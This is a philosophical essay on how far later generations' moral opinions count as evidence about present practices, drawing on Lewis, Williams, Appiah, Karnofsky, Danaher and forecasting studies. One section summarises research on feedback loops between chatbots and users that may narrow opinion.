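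An obvious objection to Lewis is that every upbringing shapes values. If the parliament founds no schools, parents, priests and advertisers will do the shaping. Lewis agreed that people had always tried to mould the young, but he pointed to two differences. First, the old attempts mostly failed. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and Lewis credited the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children with defeating such schemes. Second, and more importantly, the old teachers believed in what they taught and were bound by it themselves. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and seemly to die for his country was passing on something he valued. Lewis compared such teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new conditioners to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

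Requiring sincerity rules out the cynical propagandist, but not the planter who brought up his sons to think slavery natural, since he believed it and lived by it himself. Lewis could answer that the planter had betrayed the traditional morality common to many civilisations, which includes treating others as you would want to be treated. But then the difference between teaching and manipulation depends on whether the values are the right ones, which is what people in a value-laden choice disagree about.

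Both sides could accept a test that looks at how the values are taught instead. Teachers give reasons that the pupil can check and let her hear the other side, and she should still accept what she learned after finding out how they taught it, whereas manipulators rely on her not finding out. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued similarly that when people accept a justification of some power over them, their acceptance doesn't count if that same power produced it. Neither test works well for small children, who need some values before they can weigh reasons. Lewis followed Aristotle in thinking that feelings have to be trained first. But one can still ask whether an upbringing leaves the adult able to criticise it. The 9 that A's graduates give their schools would mean more if they had read the best case for B and had the power to change the schools.

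### Feedback without a planner

Values can also reinforce themselves without anyone intending it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this is happening between people and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train the models on what people write and prefer, the models' answers influence users, and developers then train new models on what those users write. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lock a population into false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

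Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model has one AI adviser and a group of users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own noisy measurements. The adviser combines the users' beliefs and announces the result, which each user treats as independent evidence even though it already includes her own opinion. She therefore counts that opinion twice, the adviser learns her updated belief, and the double counting repeats. Let *N* be the number of users plus the adviser, λ₁ the trust that the adviser places in each user, and λ₂ the trust that each user places in the adviser, where 1 means trusting the other party's belief as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes ever more confident of a false value. With 100 users, this happens once trust each way is slightly more than 0.1. They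 add that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking may counteract the error.

The model assumes a true value that everyone can measure, so it fits moral opinion only if there is something comparable for people to detect. But the main mistake it describes could occur with values of any kind. People in such a loop would agree confidently, each thinking that an impartial adviser had confirmed her view.

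Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum, and one was whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average started close to the middle and finished around 0.9. This shows that the loop can occur in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people, because the simulated people followed instructions on how far to trust the authority and encountered no new facts. Simple averaging would have left them near the middle, so the language model's own leanings may have contributed to the shift.

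The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. The researchers measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in these conversations. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and found that it bent downward at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

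These findings fit the hypothesis but fall well short of establishing it. New versions differ from old ones in many ways besides having newer training data, and a model that is better at certain tasks will attract more questions about them. The study also measured which subjects people raised, not what they believed, and people who all write about abortion may disagree about it. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, to test whether the replies change what people think.

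## How much later moral opinion counts as evidence

People's approval of the practices that shaped them is weak evidence, like graduates' praise for their own schools, but later people will also judge many practices that did little to shape them. Suppose a legislator learned that almost everyone in 2200 will condemn a practice she now defends. Their opinion could not make the practice wrong, as Popper argued against the moral futurists, but it might be evidence that the practice is wrong, just as a rash is evidence of measles without causing it. The strength of that evidence depends on how people form their moral opinions.

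Judges face this question because their rulings may stand for generations. Rice (2023), writing about American courts, notes that influential lower-court judges have ridiculed the idea that future morality matters to a ruling. He also observes that later lawyers care far less about a ruling's logic than about whether its outcome fits the dominant values of their time, and that lawyers now celebrate some weakly reasoned precedents. A judge who foresees that later lawyers will admire her ruling therefore learns how they will regard its outcome, but almost nothing about the quality of her legal reasoning.

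### The right side of history

Politicians who say their opponents are on the wrong side of history often seem to mean that history is heading somewhere. Critics usually reply that history doesn't work that way, as *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) points out. The appeal can also be made without assuming that history has a direction. Green (2018), in *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence*, connects it with *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the rest of her evidence. In a common philosophical example, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel and then learns that her cabin is short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning. She has learned nothing new about the fuel, and her arithmetic may be perfect, but she should trust her answer less.

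Applied to morals, the argument is roughly that the legislator should become less confident that a practice is permissible if she has reason to expect that later people will think it wrong. They will have most of the arguments she has, along with a record of what the practice did, and they will lose nothing by condemning it. When people better placed to judge a question disagree with her, she has some reason to think she has made a mistake, even if she can't find it.

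*Making Sense of the Right Side of History* also offers a version that needs no historical trajectory, and concludes that even this version fails. One of at least two reasons for doubt is that the legislator has to explain why later people are better placed to judge without assuming they are right. She can do this if they will have better medical knowledge, but if she expects them to condemn the practice because they have lost a religious faith she thinks true, she will regard them as worse placed.

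A living critic can explain her reasons, but we can only guess what people in 2200 will think, and people tend to guess that later generations will agree with them. In 2019 Vox asked fifteen experts what people do now that will be unthinkable in fifty years. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, all but one assumed that opinion would move towards the views they advocated. (The political theorist Jacob Levy answered that the idea of a "wrong side of history" would become unthinkable.) If someone bases a forecast of later opinion on her own convictions, the forecast adds no evidence for them.

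### Working out the update

Suppose the legislator's credence that the practice is wrong is 0.30. She thinks later people would condemn it with probability 0.6 if it is wrong, and with probability 0.4 if it is not, since people sometimes condemn harmless things. If she then learned for certain that they will condemn it, Bayes' theorem would give her a new credence of

(0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

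The table compares this with a case in which she trusts later people more and a case in which she doesn't trust them at all.

| Chance of condemnation if the practice is wrong | Chance if it is not wrong | Her credence if they condemn it | Her credence if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

How much she learns from later moral opinion depends on the ratio between the two chances. When they are equal, she learns nothing, even if everyone agrees. At 0.8 and 0.2, later condemnation of a practice would move her from thinking it probably acceptable to thinking it probably wrong. The arithmetic is the same for moral realists and anti-realists, though they may well choose different chances.

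In practice she can only forecast later opinion. On the most trusting row, her own numbers already imply a probability of 0.38 that later people will condemn the practice (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2). Suppose she raises this to 0.7 after seeing surveys of young people, and that the surveys are evidence about the morality of the practice only through what they show about later opinion. Her credence that the practice is wrong becomes 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.47. If she has no surveys and only consults her own views, her forecast stays at 0.38 and her credence at 0.30. The experts who answered Vox would have needed independent grounds for their forecasts before those forecasts could support their opinions.

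The same calculation bears on a question the essayist Gwern raises in *The Narrowing Circle*. If people can predict what moral progress they will make, why haven't they already made it? Someone who knew that her guess about a coin toss would be wrong would guess the other side. In the legislator's case, the possible later credences of 0.63 and 0.10, weighted by their probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, average 0.30. She cannot coherently expect later opinion to make her more confident that the practice is wrong, because if she did, she ought to be more confident already. Gwern allows that some people may make progress before their society does, because they are unusually clever or attentive, or because they are young and uncommitted.

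The number of people who hold a view also matters less than it seems to. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.3 that the practice is wrong, and thinks a society has a 0.8 chance of condemning it if it is wrong and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. If two societies that had never been in contact both condemned it, her credence would rise to 0.87. If the second had merely copied the first, it would rise only to 0.63. Similarly, when a billion people learned a view from the same textbooks, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to a billion.

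### If values only drift

Moral opinion that drifts at random can still seem to approach the truth, because its typical distance from today's opinion grows with the square root of the time between them. If opinion moves one unit up or down at random each year, independently of other years, the change over *t* years is the sum of *t* steps. When we square that sum, each step's square contributes 1, and the products of different steps average to zero because they are negative as often as positive. The expected squared distance is therefore *t*, and the typical distance is √*t*.

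At this rate, a historian working in 2026 would typically find that opinion was 20 units from her own in 1626, 10 in 1926 and 5 in 2001. She should expect it to be 5 units from her own by 2051, 10 by 2126 and 20 by 2426.

If values change this way, later people are no more likely to condemn a wrong practice than one that isn't wrong, and the top row of the table applies to the legislator. The objection doesn't show that values do change this way.

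Even a weak tendency towards the truth would eventually outweigh random drift. Suppose opinion drifts as before but also moves a tenth of a unit each year towards a distant truth. After 25 years this tendency will have moved opinion 2.5 units, compared with typical random movement of 5. After a century both are 10, and after four centuries the tendency accounts for 40 units and random movement for 20. Opinion in the far future would then be a much better guide than opinion a generation from now, but also much harder to forecast.

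Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a way to test for such a tendency. He imagines a culture's values as 26 settings, each between −1 and +1. If, for example, +0.8 is the correct setting for racial equality and cultures tend to improve, those near +0.8 should stay close to it, and those at −0.6 should move towards it over the centuries, with some relapses. If values drift, cultures should be able to leave any setting easily, and trends should be temporary and run in both directions. Researchers would need records of moral attitudes in many cultures over centuries or millennia, and Schwitzgebel concedes that such a study would be difficult to do well.

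The test could rule out drift, but a positive result would not show that the values people settle on are true. Cultures might settle on whatever values suit rich countries or flatter the people who hold them, so we also need to know why cultures settle on the values they do.

### What might pull opinion towards the truth

Michael Huemer thinks moral opinion has grown more liberal because people have been coming to see that liberalism is correct. His argument, as Cofnas (2019) reports it in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, is that societies around the world have for centuries been moving in a liberal direction on slavery, war, torture, execution, democracy, women's suffrage and segregation. By "liberal" he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Huemer finds it hard to explain such a broad trend in any other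 way without relying on large coincidences.

The breadth of the movement does count against pure drift. If opinion on seven questions moved independently and at random, the chance that all seven would go the same way would be 1 in 64. But the questions are connected, because someone who comes to believe in human equality will change her mind about several of them at once. The societies are connected too. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the history fits moral anti-realism better than Huemer's realism. On his account, countries that trade, share information and have lived through the same world wars could be expected to develop similar values, and it is partly an accident that those values are liberal. If he is right, the legislator should treat the agreement of many modern countries more like the copied verdict than like independent verdicts.

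Moral judgments can also improve simply because people know more facts. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that people who stopped executing witches made no moral advance, because they had merely stopped believing in witches. Nobody calls a man humane for not setting mousetraps when he thinks his house has no mice. Lewis's point is fair as a judgment of character, but it matters less to someone looking for evidence. If the case for a punishment depends on whether it deters crime, people who know whether it does are more likely to judge the punishment correctly, however humane they are. Later people won't know more in every respect, though. People in 2200 will have better statistics about a practice that ended in 2100, but no experience of living under it.

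Moral progress can happen without anyone having a new moral insight. *The dynamics of moral progress*, which takes the abolition of slavery as its example, attributes such changes mainly to shifts in the social, economic and epistemic conditions under which people judge their own practices. Arguments can still contribute, and Rehren (2024) distinguishes moral reasoning that causes progress directly from reasoning that causes it indirectly. For instance, an argument might persuade only a few legislators, who then pass a law that changes the habits of people who never heard the argument. Their later approval would be some evidence that they can live with the law, but it would add little support for the argument itself.

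Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give an evolutionary account of why conditions matter, which Cofnas also summarises. Strangers could bring our ancestors disease, attack and competition for food, or trade and mates. Buchanan and Powell think human moral psychology evolved to respond to signs of either, so that people extend their concern beyond their own group when they feel safe and restrict it when they feel threatened. One can see safety as removing a distortion, since frightened people judge strangers badly. The theory also implies that poverty or war would bring back the old exclusions. A forecast of moral opinion in 2200 is therefore partly a forecast of living standards, and the legislator should give little weight to the views of people she expects to be hungry and afraid.

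In *Moral Teleology*, the boldest recent defence of progress, Sauer argues that social change is biased towards improvement because the processes that pass norms from one generation to the next are not morally neutral. He does not claim that improvement is guaranteed or that it has a final destination. Growing societies extend the benefits of cooperation to more people, scientists discredit supposed differences between groups, social movements win rights, and people who try new ways of living show that an oppressive norm was never necessary. Institutions then preserve what people have learned, so later generations need not relearn it. Sauer holds that none of this requires mind-independent moral facts.

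Sauer's theory gives an anti-realist a reason to respect later moral opinion, because later norms will have survived more trials. It helps less in judging a particular norm, because a process that tends toward improvement overall can still take many bad turns. Sauer also says improvement depends on matching the forces it describes with the right institutions, and institutions can preserve mistakes as well as discoveries.

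Philip Kitcher, in *Moral Progress* (2021), likewise sees progress as an escape from problems rather than an approach to a fixed goal. He thinks slavery, the subordination of women and the persecution of same-sex love lasted so long largely because the people they hurt had no part in discussing them. Some had also learned to accept the roles others assigned them. His remedy is to bring everyone affected into the discussion, give them the best information available, and have each try to understand how the others see the problem.

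Of these reasons for trusting later opinion, I expect the inclusion of previously excluded people to matter most, because they add evidence that nobody else had.

An enslaved woman knew things about slavery that a planter could not learn from his account books and had strong reasons not to ask about. Later moral opinion improves by including what people like her know, but only on questions about groups that can speak. This gives no reason to expect later people to judge well about animals or about generations after their own.

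### A rival explanation

Cofnas accepts that many societies have become more liberal but denies that moral truth played any part. He gives a *debunking* explanation, one that traces a belief to causes that would have produced it whether or not it was true. On his account, nomadic foragers restrained would-be tyrants and lived as equals, at least among the men, because most people dislike being bullied. Farming then supported large populations, armies and rulers, and hierarchical states destroyed or absorbed the foragers around them. Since then, oppressed majorities have resisted whenever they could. Modern liberalism is therefore partly a return to the foragers' arrangement, and self-interest produced both.

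Self-interest does not explain why people come to care about the rights of others, so Cofnas adds empathy to his explanation. As governments suppress violence, people see less of it and grow more sensitive to it, which makes them demand still gentler laws. He argues that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors' relatives and partners in cooperation, and so doesn't detect moral truth either. He also warns that better behaviour doesn't always reflect a change in moral opinion. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but nobody thinks that Americans came to disapprove of murder twice as much.

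Cofnas also argues from revolutions. In 1780 an enslaved woman known as Bett, later Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges answered the Declaration of the Rights of Man with a declaration of the rights of woman, but the revolutionaries banned women's clubs in 1793 and executed her. If the men who made these revolutions had recognised a moral truth about equality, Cofnas asks, why didn't they apply it to everyone? He thinks they and the people who followed them wanted better treatment for themselves.

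That may be a good account of their motives, but Freeman's motive for suing doesn't affect whether her argument was sound. She pointed out that a principle her opponents had publicly accepted applied to her, and anyone could check whether it did. Self-interest can lead people to good arguments as well as bad ones. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, also identifies a gap in Cofnas's explanation. Some philosophers in the tradition of Hobbes hold that morality consists of rules which rational people would accept for their own benefit. If they are right, a process driven by rational self-interest could lead people towards moral truth.

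The debunking argument is most damaging to a realist who thinks moral truth has no connection with interests or feelings. Cofnas gives her a reason to expect later people to become more liberal whether or not liberalism is true, which brings the two chances in the table closer together. The argument may not trouble someone who wants to know what she would value after reflection, because she can regard peace, empathy and the power to refuse mistreatment as good conditions for reflection, whatever their evolutionary origin. Cofnas himself claims only that convergence doesn't support realism over anti-realism, though he would claim more if his explanation proved to be the better one.

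### Where concern has narrowed

Gwern suspects that the trend Huemer and Cofnas try to explain is partly a result of how people choose their examples. Peter Singer and others describe a circle of moral concern that expands from the family to the nation, to humanity and then to animals. Gwern answers that modern Westerners have also excluded many beings from the circle. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state and took care not to offend the gods, whereas a developer today may delay construction for the sake of Iceland's elves but still builds in the end. Medieval courts put rats and insects on trial and sometimes acquitted them. Gwern's other examples include fetuses, prisoners, graves and family estates.

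If atheism is true, it seems that nobody lost any protection, because the gods were never there to be wronged. But this reasoning also shows how easily we can count each expansion as moral progress and attribute each contraction to better knowledge of the facts. Abortion and infanticide are harder to dismiss this way. Gwern notes that societies have at various times treated them as normal, required them, banned them and permitted them again. Schwitzgebel would expect drift to produce this kind of movement in both directions.

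Gwern's examples count against the claim that morality as a whole moves in one direction, but they count less against the claim that particular changes, such as the abolition of slavery, happened for good reasons. A forecaster should therefore look at the history of the specific question and be wary of extending a general trend to it.

### When later opinion deserves weight

Later condemnation of a practice is good evidence against it only if people would be much less likely to condemn it if it were harmless. Free debate helps because critics can expose errors on either side, but it is not enough, since people in a free society may also adopt views because they sound kind or win them status. A verdict counts for more if the people who reach it know the relevant facts, if those affected by the practice have been able to speak, and if societies with little contact reach it separately. It also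 counts for more when acting on it is expensive. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, a cost that is hard to explain by taxpayers' self-interest.

Indoctrination makes later moral opinion weaker evidence. In 1861 Representative Stanton warned Congress about the progress of public opinion in the free states, where both sides could usually publish, although a mob in Illinois had killed the antislavery editor Elijah Lovejoy in 1837. Southern states punished people for circulating abolitionist writings, and in 1835 a crowd in Charleston burned sacks of them taken from the post office. A senator who expected white Southerners to keep approving of slavery under those conditions should have put the chance of their approval at perhaps 0.95 whether or not slavery was wrong, so he should not have counted their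 approval as evidence either way.

Dissent from such a place can be strong evidence. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in Charleston and became abolitionists. Suppose that people raised as they were would condemn a practice with probability 0.10 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is not. Their condemnation is then ten times as likely if the practice is wrong. A forecaster's probability that the practice is wrong should rise from 0.30 to 0.81 on learning that such people would come to condemn it.

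## Finding present practices that may be gravely wrong

A forecaster has to think of a practice before she can ask what people raised like the Grimké sisters would say about it. That was easy with slavery in 1861, because the whole country was arguing about it. But a goal set for the next two centuries may also protect practices that hardly anyone now questions. Before setting such a goal, a decision-maker needs some idea of how likely her society is to be doing something terrible without knowing it, and of where to look.

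Williams thinks it very likely that some present practices amount to a *moral catastrophe*, his term for wrongdoing that meets three conditions. It must be serious, which means closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must be large in scale, so one wrongful execution does not qualify. And many members of the society must share responsibility for it. American slavery meets this last condition because people who never owned a slave still bought slave-produced goods, and many others failed to oppose slavery as they should have. A secret massacre by a handful of officials would not meet it, however many people they killed.

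### Williams's two arguments

Williams's inductive argument starts from other societies, nearly all of which oppressed people because of race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars, and routinely tortured prisoners. Many of the people responsible seem to have believed they were acting well. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Like the Romans, we know how far our values have improved on earlier ones, but not how much improvement is still to come. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the first to get everything right.

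The disjunctive argument does not depend on history. Williams asks readers with political causes to imagine that all those causes have succeeded. Their ideal society could still be wrong about who counts morally, what harms them, how binding promises are, how to share wealth, how to punish, whom to help abroad, or what it owes to later generations.

On many of these questions, a society could also err in either direction. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States permits about a million killings a year. If the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, and a pig is one hundredth as conscious as a person, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, a moral mistake in American culture has led about a million women a year to raise children they had not planned, greatly harming their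 own lives. Williams also mentions the little-considered possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness whose misery nobody has noticed.

Someone might be 95 per cent confident, for each of fifteen practices, that it is not catastrophic. If the possible errors are independent, her confidence that none of the fifteen is catastrophic should be

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

She trusts each practice, but she should think it more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe. This conclusion depends a good deal on the assumptions.

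| Confidence in each of 15 practices | Relation between the possible errors | Chance that none is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Independent | 46% |
| 99% | Independent | 86% |
| 95% | Perfectly correlated (all are wrong or none is) | 95% |
| 95% | Mutually exclusive (at most one is wrong) | 25% |

Williams considers his figures conservative, since a full list would be much longer than fifteen and would include some practices with more than a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophic. But if we were 99 per cent confident that each practice was not catastrophic, it would take 69 independent practices to make a catastrophe more likely than not. A few courses in applied ethics could supply that many, though they would hardly be independent. For example, whether factory farming, fishing and experiments on animals are wrong depends in each case on how much animals matter. If the original fifteen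 practices depended entirely on five questions, with three practices to each, the chance that none is catastrophic would rise from 46 to 77 per cent.

Williams also notes that some errors exclude each other, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. This strengthens his argument only slightly. If fourteen of the fifteen practices formed seven such pairs, the chance that none is catastrophic would fall by about one percentage point. It would fall to 25 per cent only if every possible error excluded all the others, and no realistic list is like that.

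The calculation doesn't determine whether we should start from 95 or 99 per cent confidence. The inductive argument gives us a reason to choose the lower number, because our predecessors were so often certain and wrong. A Roman, for example, would surely have been at least 99 per cent confident that slavery was acceptable.

### The realist premise and the historical record

Williams says that anyone who denies that moral catastrophes are possible can reject all his scenarios at once. Someone who is merely unsure can lower her estimate instead. Suppose she is 70% confident that a whole society can be catastrophically wrong, and her doubts about the fifteen practices apply only if this is true. Her probability of at least one catastrophe falls to 0.7 × 0.54, or about 0.38, which is still much too high to ignore.

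Some philosophers hold that people do nothing wrong when the information available to them could not have revealed their duty. On this view, a society could not commit a catastrophic wrong that it had no way to detect, but its practices could still harm their victims just as badly. So a decision-maker who accepts the view can ask whether her society is inflicting terrible harm on beings who matter morally.

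Williams says that he is not a historian and that his reading of the past is largely an impression. The cruelties he lists are hard to dispute, but his claim that societies committed them *unknowingly* is weaker, because in many cases somebody knew they were wrong. Danaher cites a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* as a sign that some Greeks already contested slavery, and the slaves themselves surely knew they were being wronged. The record therefore gives more support to the suspicion that we are ignoring a wrong some people have already pointed out than to the suspicion that we are committing one nobody has thought of.

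The induction could also fail because modern societies differ from earlier ones. For most of history doctors' treatments did little good, but a patient in 1950 would have been mistaken to conclude that penicillin was useless. She could still have correctly suspected that her doctors were badly wrong about something, since many of them smoked. Williams needs only this weaker kind of conclusion, that some present practice is gravely wrong. He uses it to argue for faster moral inquiry and for keeping resources in reserve, without identifying the practice.

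### Appiah's signs

If past wrongs usually had critics, we can look for present ones by studying how people respond to criticism. Appiah's *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010) suggests three signs that a practice is headed for condemnation. First, people have already heard the arguments against it, as they had heard the case against slavery for centuries. Second, its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity rather than offer moral arguments. Third, its supporters avoid learning things that would trouble them, which Appiah calls strategic ignorance. People who ate slave-grown sugar didn't think about how it reached them, so abolitionists published drawings of the holds of slave ships.

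Appiah's four candidates were the American prison system, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and damage to the environment.

Slavery fits the signs less well than he suggests. By the 1830s its American defenders were offering many moral arguments. John C. Calhoun told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good", and Southern ministers defended it from the Bible. An observer who required the second sign might have failed to identify slavery as a grave wrong when its defenders were most determined to keep it.

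The signs can also pick out a practice that later people accept. Appiah names Prohibition as a movement that came to seem misguided, but drinking in 1910 showed all three signs to some degree. Temperance campaigners had made their case for generations. Many drinkers answered that people had always drunk and always would, though some argued from personal liberty. A man who enjoyed the saloon had reason not to ask how other customers treated their families when they went home.

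Eugenics is a harder test. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws meant to stop the "unfit" from having children, and almost everyone now condemns this. The practice had critics at the time, including the Catholic Church and the writer G. K. Chesterton. But its defenders appealed to preventing suffering and to duties to future generations rather than to tradition. When the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a nation that may ask its best citizens to give their lives may also ask others for a smaller sacrifice.

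A eugenicist could even have used the signs to condemn unrestricted childbearing. He would have said that the arguments against it were well known, that people defended it by appealing to custom and human nature, and that the comfortable classes avoided looking inside asylums.

The signs show that people have stopped thinking about a practice, but people also stop thinking about harmless practices. Suppose 80 per cent of gravely wrong practices show all three signs, and 40 per cent of acceptable practices do too. If a practice initially has a 5 per cent chance of being gravely wrong, finding all three signs would raise that chance to about 10 per cent. That is a good reason to examine the practice, but not yet to ban it.

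### Karnofsky's guidelines

Karnofsky looks for principles that would have led people to better views than their neighbours held. He recommends three guidelines, which he finds powerful but has reservations about.

Karnofsky starts with *systemization*, deriving moral judgments from a few principles instead of relying on intuition in each case. Intuitions about cases tend to favour what is convenient or fashionable, people confuse disgust with disapproval, and nobody has reliable intuitions about anything as complicated as an economic policy. People can examine a few principles far more closely than thousands of separate reactions. He compares this with physics, where someone who knows the law of gravitation can predict the motion of objects she has never seen fall.

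Karnofsky calls his main principle *thin utilitarianism*. It requires consistent weights for comparing any two benefits or harms. If saving a child from drowning is worth more than paying for another child's education, some number of educations must be worth more than the rescue. So enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. He bases this on work by the economist John Harsanyi, which he takes to show that an ethics based on other people's needs and wants should be some form of utilitarianism. He does not assume that pleasure is the only good, and he keeps separate rules against deceiving people and breaking his word.

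His remaining guideline, *sentientism*, is that every being capable of pleasure or suffering counts. Together, the three guidelines suggest that factory farming may be gravely wrong, because it makes billions of animals suffer. They also seem to have a good record. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian who died in 1832, called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and an end to the criminalisation of homosexual acts.

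An obvious objection is that the guidelines presuppose their answers. Someone who believes that abortion is the great wrong of the age thinks a fetus matters before it can feel anything, but assuming sentientism rules out her view from the start. Someone else may think widespread divorce is a grave breach of faith, but under thin utilitarianism a broken vow matters mainly for its effects on people's lives. We can therefore use the guidelines to find where a society has misapplied its concern for suffering, but not to discover that concern for suffering was the wrong place to start.

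Bentham's record has the same weakness, since we judge his successes by the standards of people who now agree with him. Other utilitarians did less well even by those standards. John Stuart Mill argued for women's equality, but he worked for the East India Company and defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians, if it improved them. A eugenicist could have accepted thin utilitarianism and argued that small benefits to millions outweighed the harm to the people he sterilised. The principle alone would not have refuted him, though better biology would have refuted much of his case.

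The guidelines are most useful to someone who already accepts them but has not worked out what they imply. For example, if she thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs but has never asked how farmers keep hens, she may be mistaken by her own standards.

### Mapping the values people might adopt

Both methods work best on complaints that people have already made. Danaher proposes a broader search, which he calls *axiological futurism* (axiology is the study of what is good or bad). He wants researchers to map the values that future societies might hold and how they might come to hold them. He compares this to scenario planning and does not claim to predict which values societies will adopt.

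In Danaher's scheme, a society's values consist of a list of goods and evils, a view of which beings matter, a ranking of these goods and beings, and an attitude towards them, such as promoting or protecting them. Values can change when people add or remove a good, widen or narrow the circle of beings who matter, or revise the ranking. Some changes begin with ideas, as when someone exposes an inconsistency, and others begin with material conditions. Danaher suggests it is probably no accident that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun to reduce the need for slave labour. He expects ideas and material conditions to influence each other.

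A decision-maker can use the scheme as a checklist by asking, for each possible moral change, which of her society's practices would look gravely wrong after it. If the moral circle widened to include more animals, their treatment on farms and in laboratories would come under suspicion. If people ranked friendship above money, they might condemn working hours that leave too little time for family and friends.

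There are far too many possible value systems to consider them all. Danaher's sample list has ten goods, including pleasure, knowledge, family and food, and these alone can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. He excludes some value systems as too implausible to matter, such as one whose only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees, but gives no precise test for excluding others.

In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) gives a test for whether a possible change in values is realistic. There must be some positive reason to think it could happen, such as a mechanism we understand or a historical precedent. It is not enough that nothing we know rules it out. The society of knee-scratchers fails this test. The society that chooses among infants and kills the rest passes, because many societies have accepted infanticide and artificial wombs could weaken the attachment that now protects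 newborns.

Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too heavily on lists of goods that philosophers already recognise. Few people spoke of sustainability as a value before the late twentieth century. English society treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century but now hardly cares about it. Hopster suggests looking at the problems societies will face, since people often develop new values in response to new problems. This helps, but someone applying his test in 1900 might well have missed sustainability, because the problems behind it had little precedent and few people understood their causes.

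When the aim is to guide action, Hopster recommends concentrating on the realistic changes in values that would do the most harm. He compares this to climate policy, where planners should consider a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation even if scientists think it very unlikely this century. The advice suits a designer who wants to guard against a decline in values. Someone looking for her own society's errors has to ask instead which realistic change in values would reveal the greatest harm in what people do now.

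### Forecasting opinion from arguments

A group of researchers in Sweden has tried to predict which moral opinions will spread, something Danaher avoids. Their theory begins with the finding that moral arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. A position has an *argument advantage* if arguments of the widely accepted kinds support it better than they support its opposite. The theory predicts that such positions will gain support, and that those with a larger advantage will gain it faster.

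Suppose there are 2,000 liberals and 2,000 conservatives, and each group is evenly divided on some question. Everyone hears an argument from one person chosen at random, so in each group about 500 people on each side hear from an opponent. If a tenth of the conservatives who hear an opponent change their minds, 50 move each way and conservatives stay evenly divided. Among liberals who hear an opponent, suppose a tenth move towards the position with the advantage but only a twentieth move away from it, so 50 move towards it and 25 away. In the next round, conservatives hear that position slightly more often than its opposite, so they begin to move towards it too.

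Souza's thesis, *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (2020), describes an early test of the theory that used 74 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Opinion had moved in the liberal direction on 58 of them, and differences in argument advantage explained about half of the variation in opinion change. Souza found a similar pattern in Brazil. Pontus Strimling, one of the theory's originators, co-supervised the thesis.

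Explaining known trends is easier than predicting new ones, so Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next survey results came out. To measure argument advantage, they asked people a question, such as whether they favoured the death penalty, and had them tick the arguments that supported their own answer and those they thought their opponents would use. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtracted the share of people who chose it for "no" from the share who chose it for "yes". The argument advantage is the average of these differences and runs from −1 to 1.

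The table compares the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) of their method, a forecast of no change, and a forecast that extends past trends.

| Forecast | 2010 to 2018, tested in retrospect on 63 opinions | 2018 to 2021, published in advance, 60 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Past trend continues | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Argument advantage | 4.5 | 5.4 |

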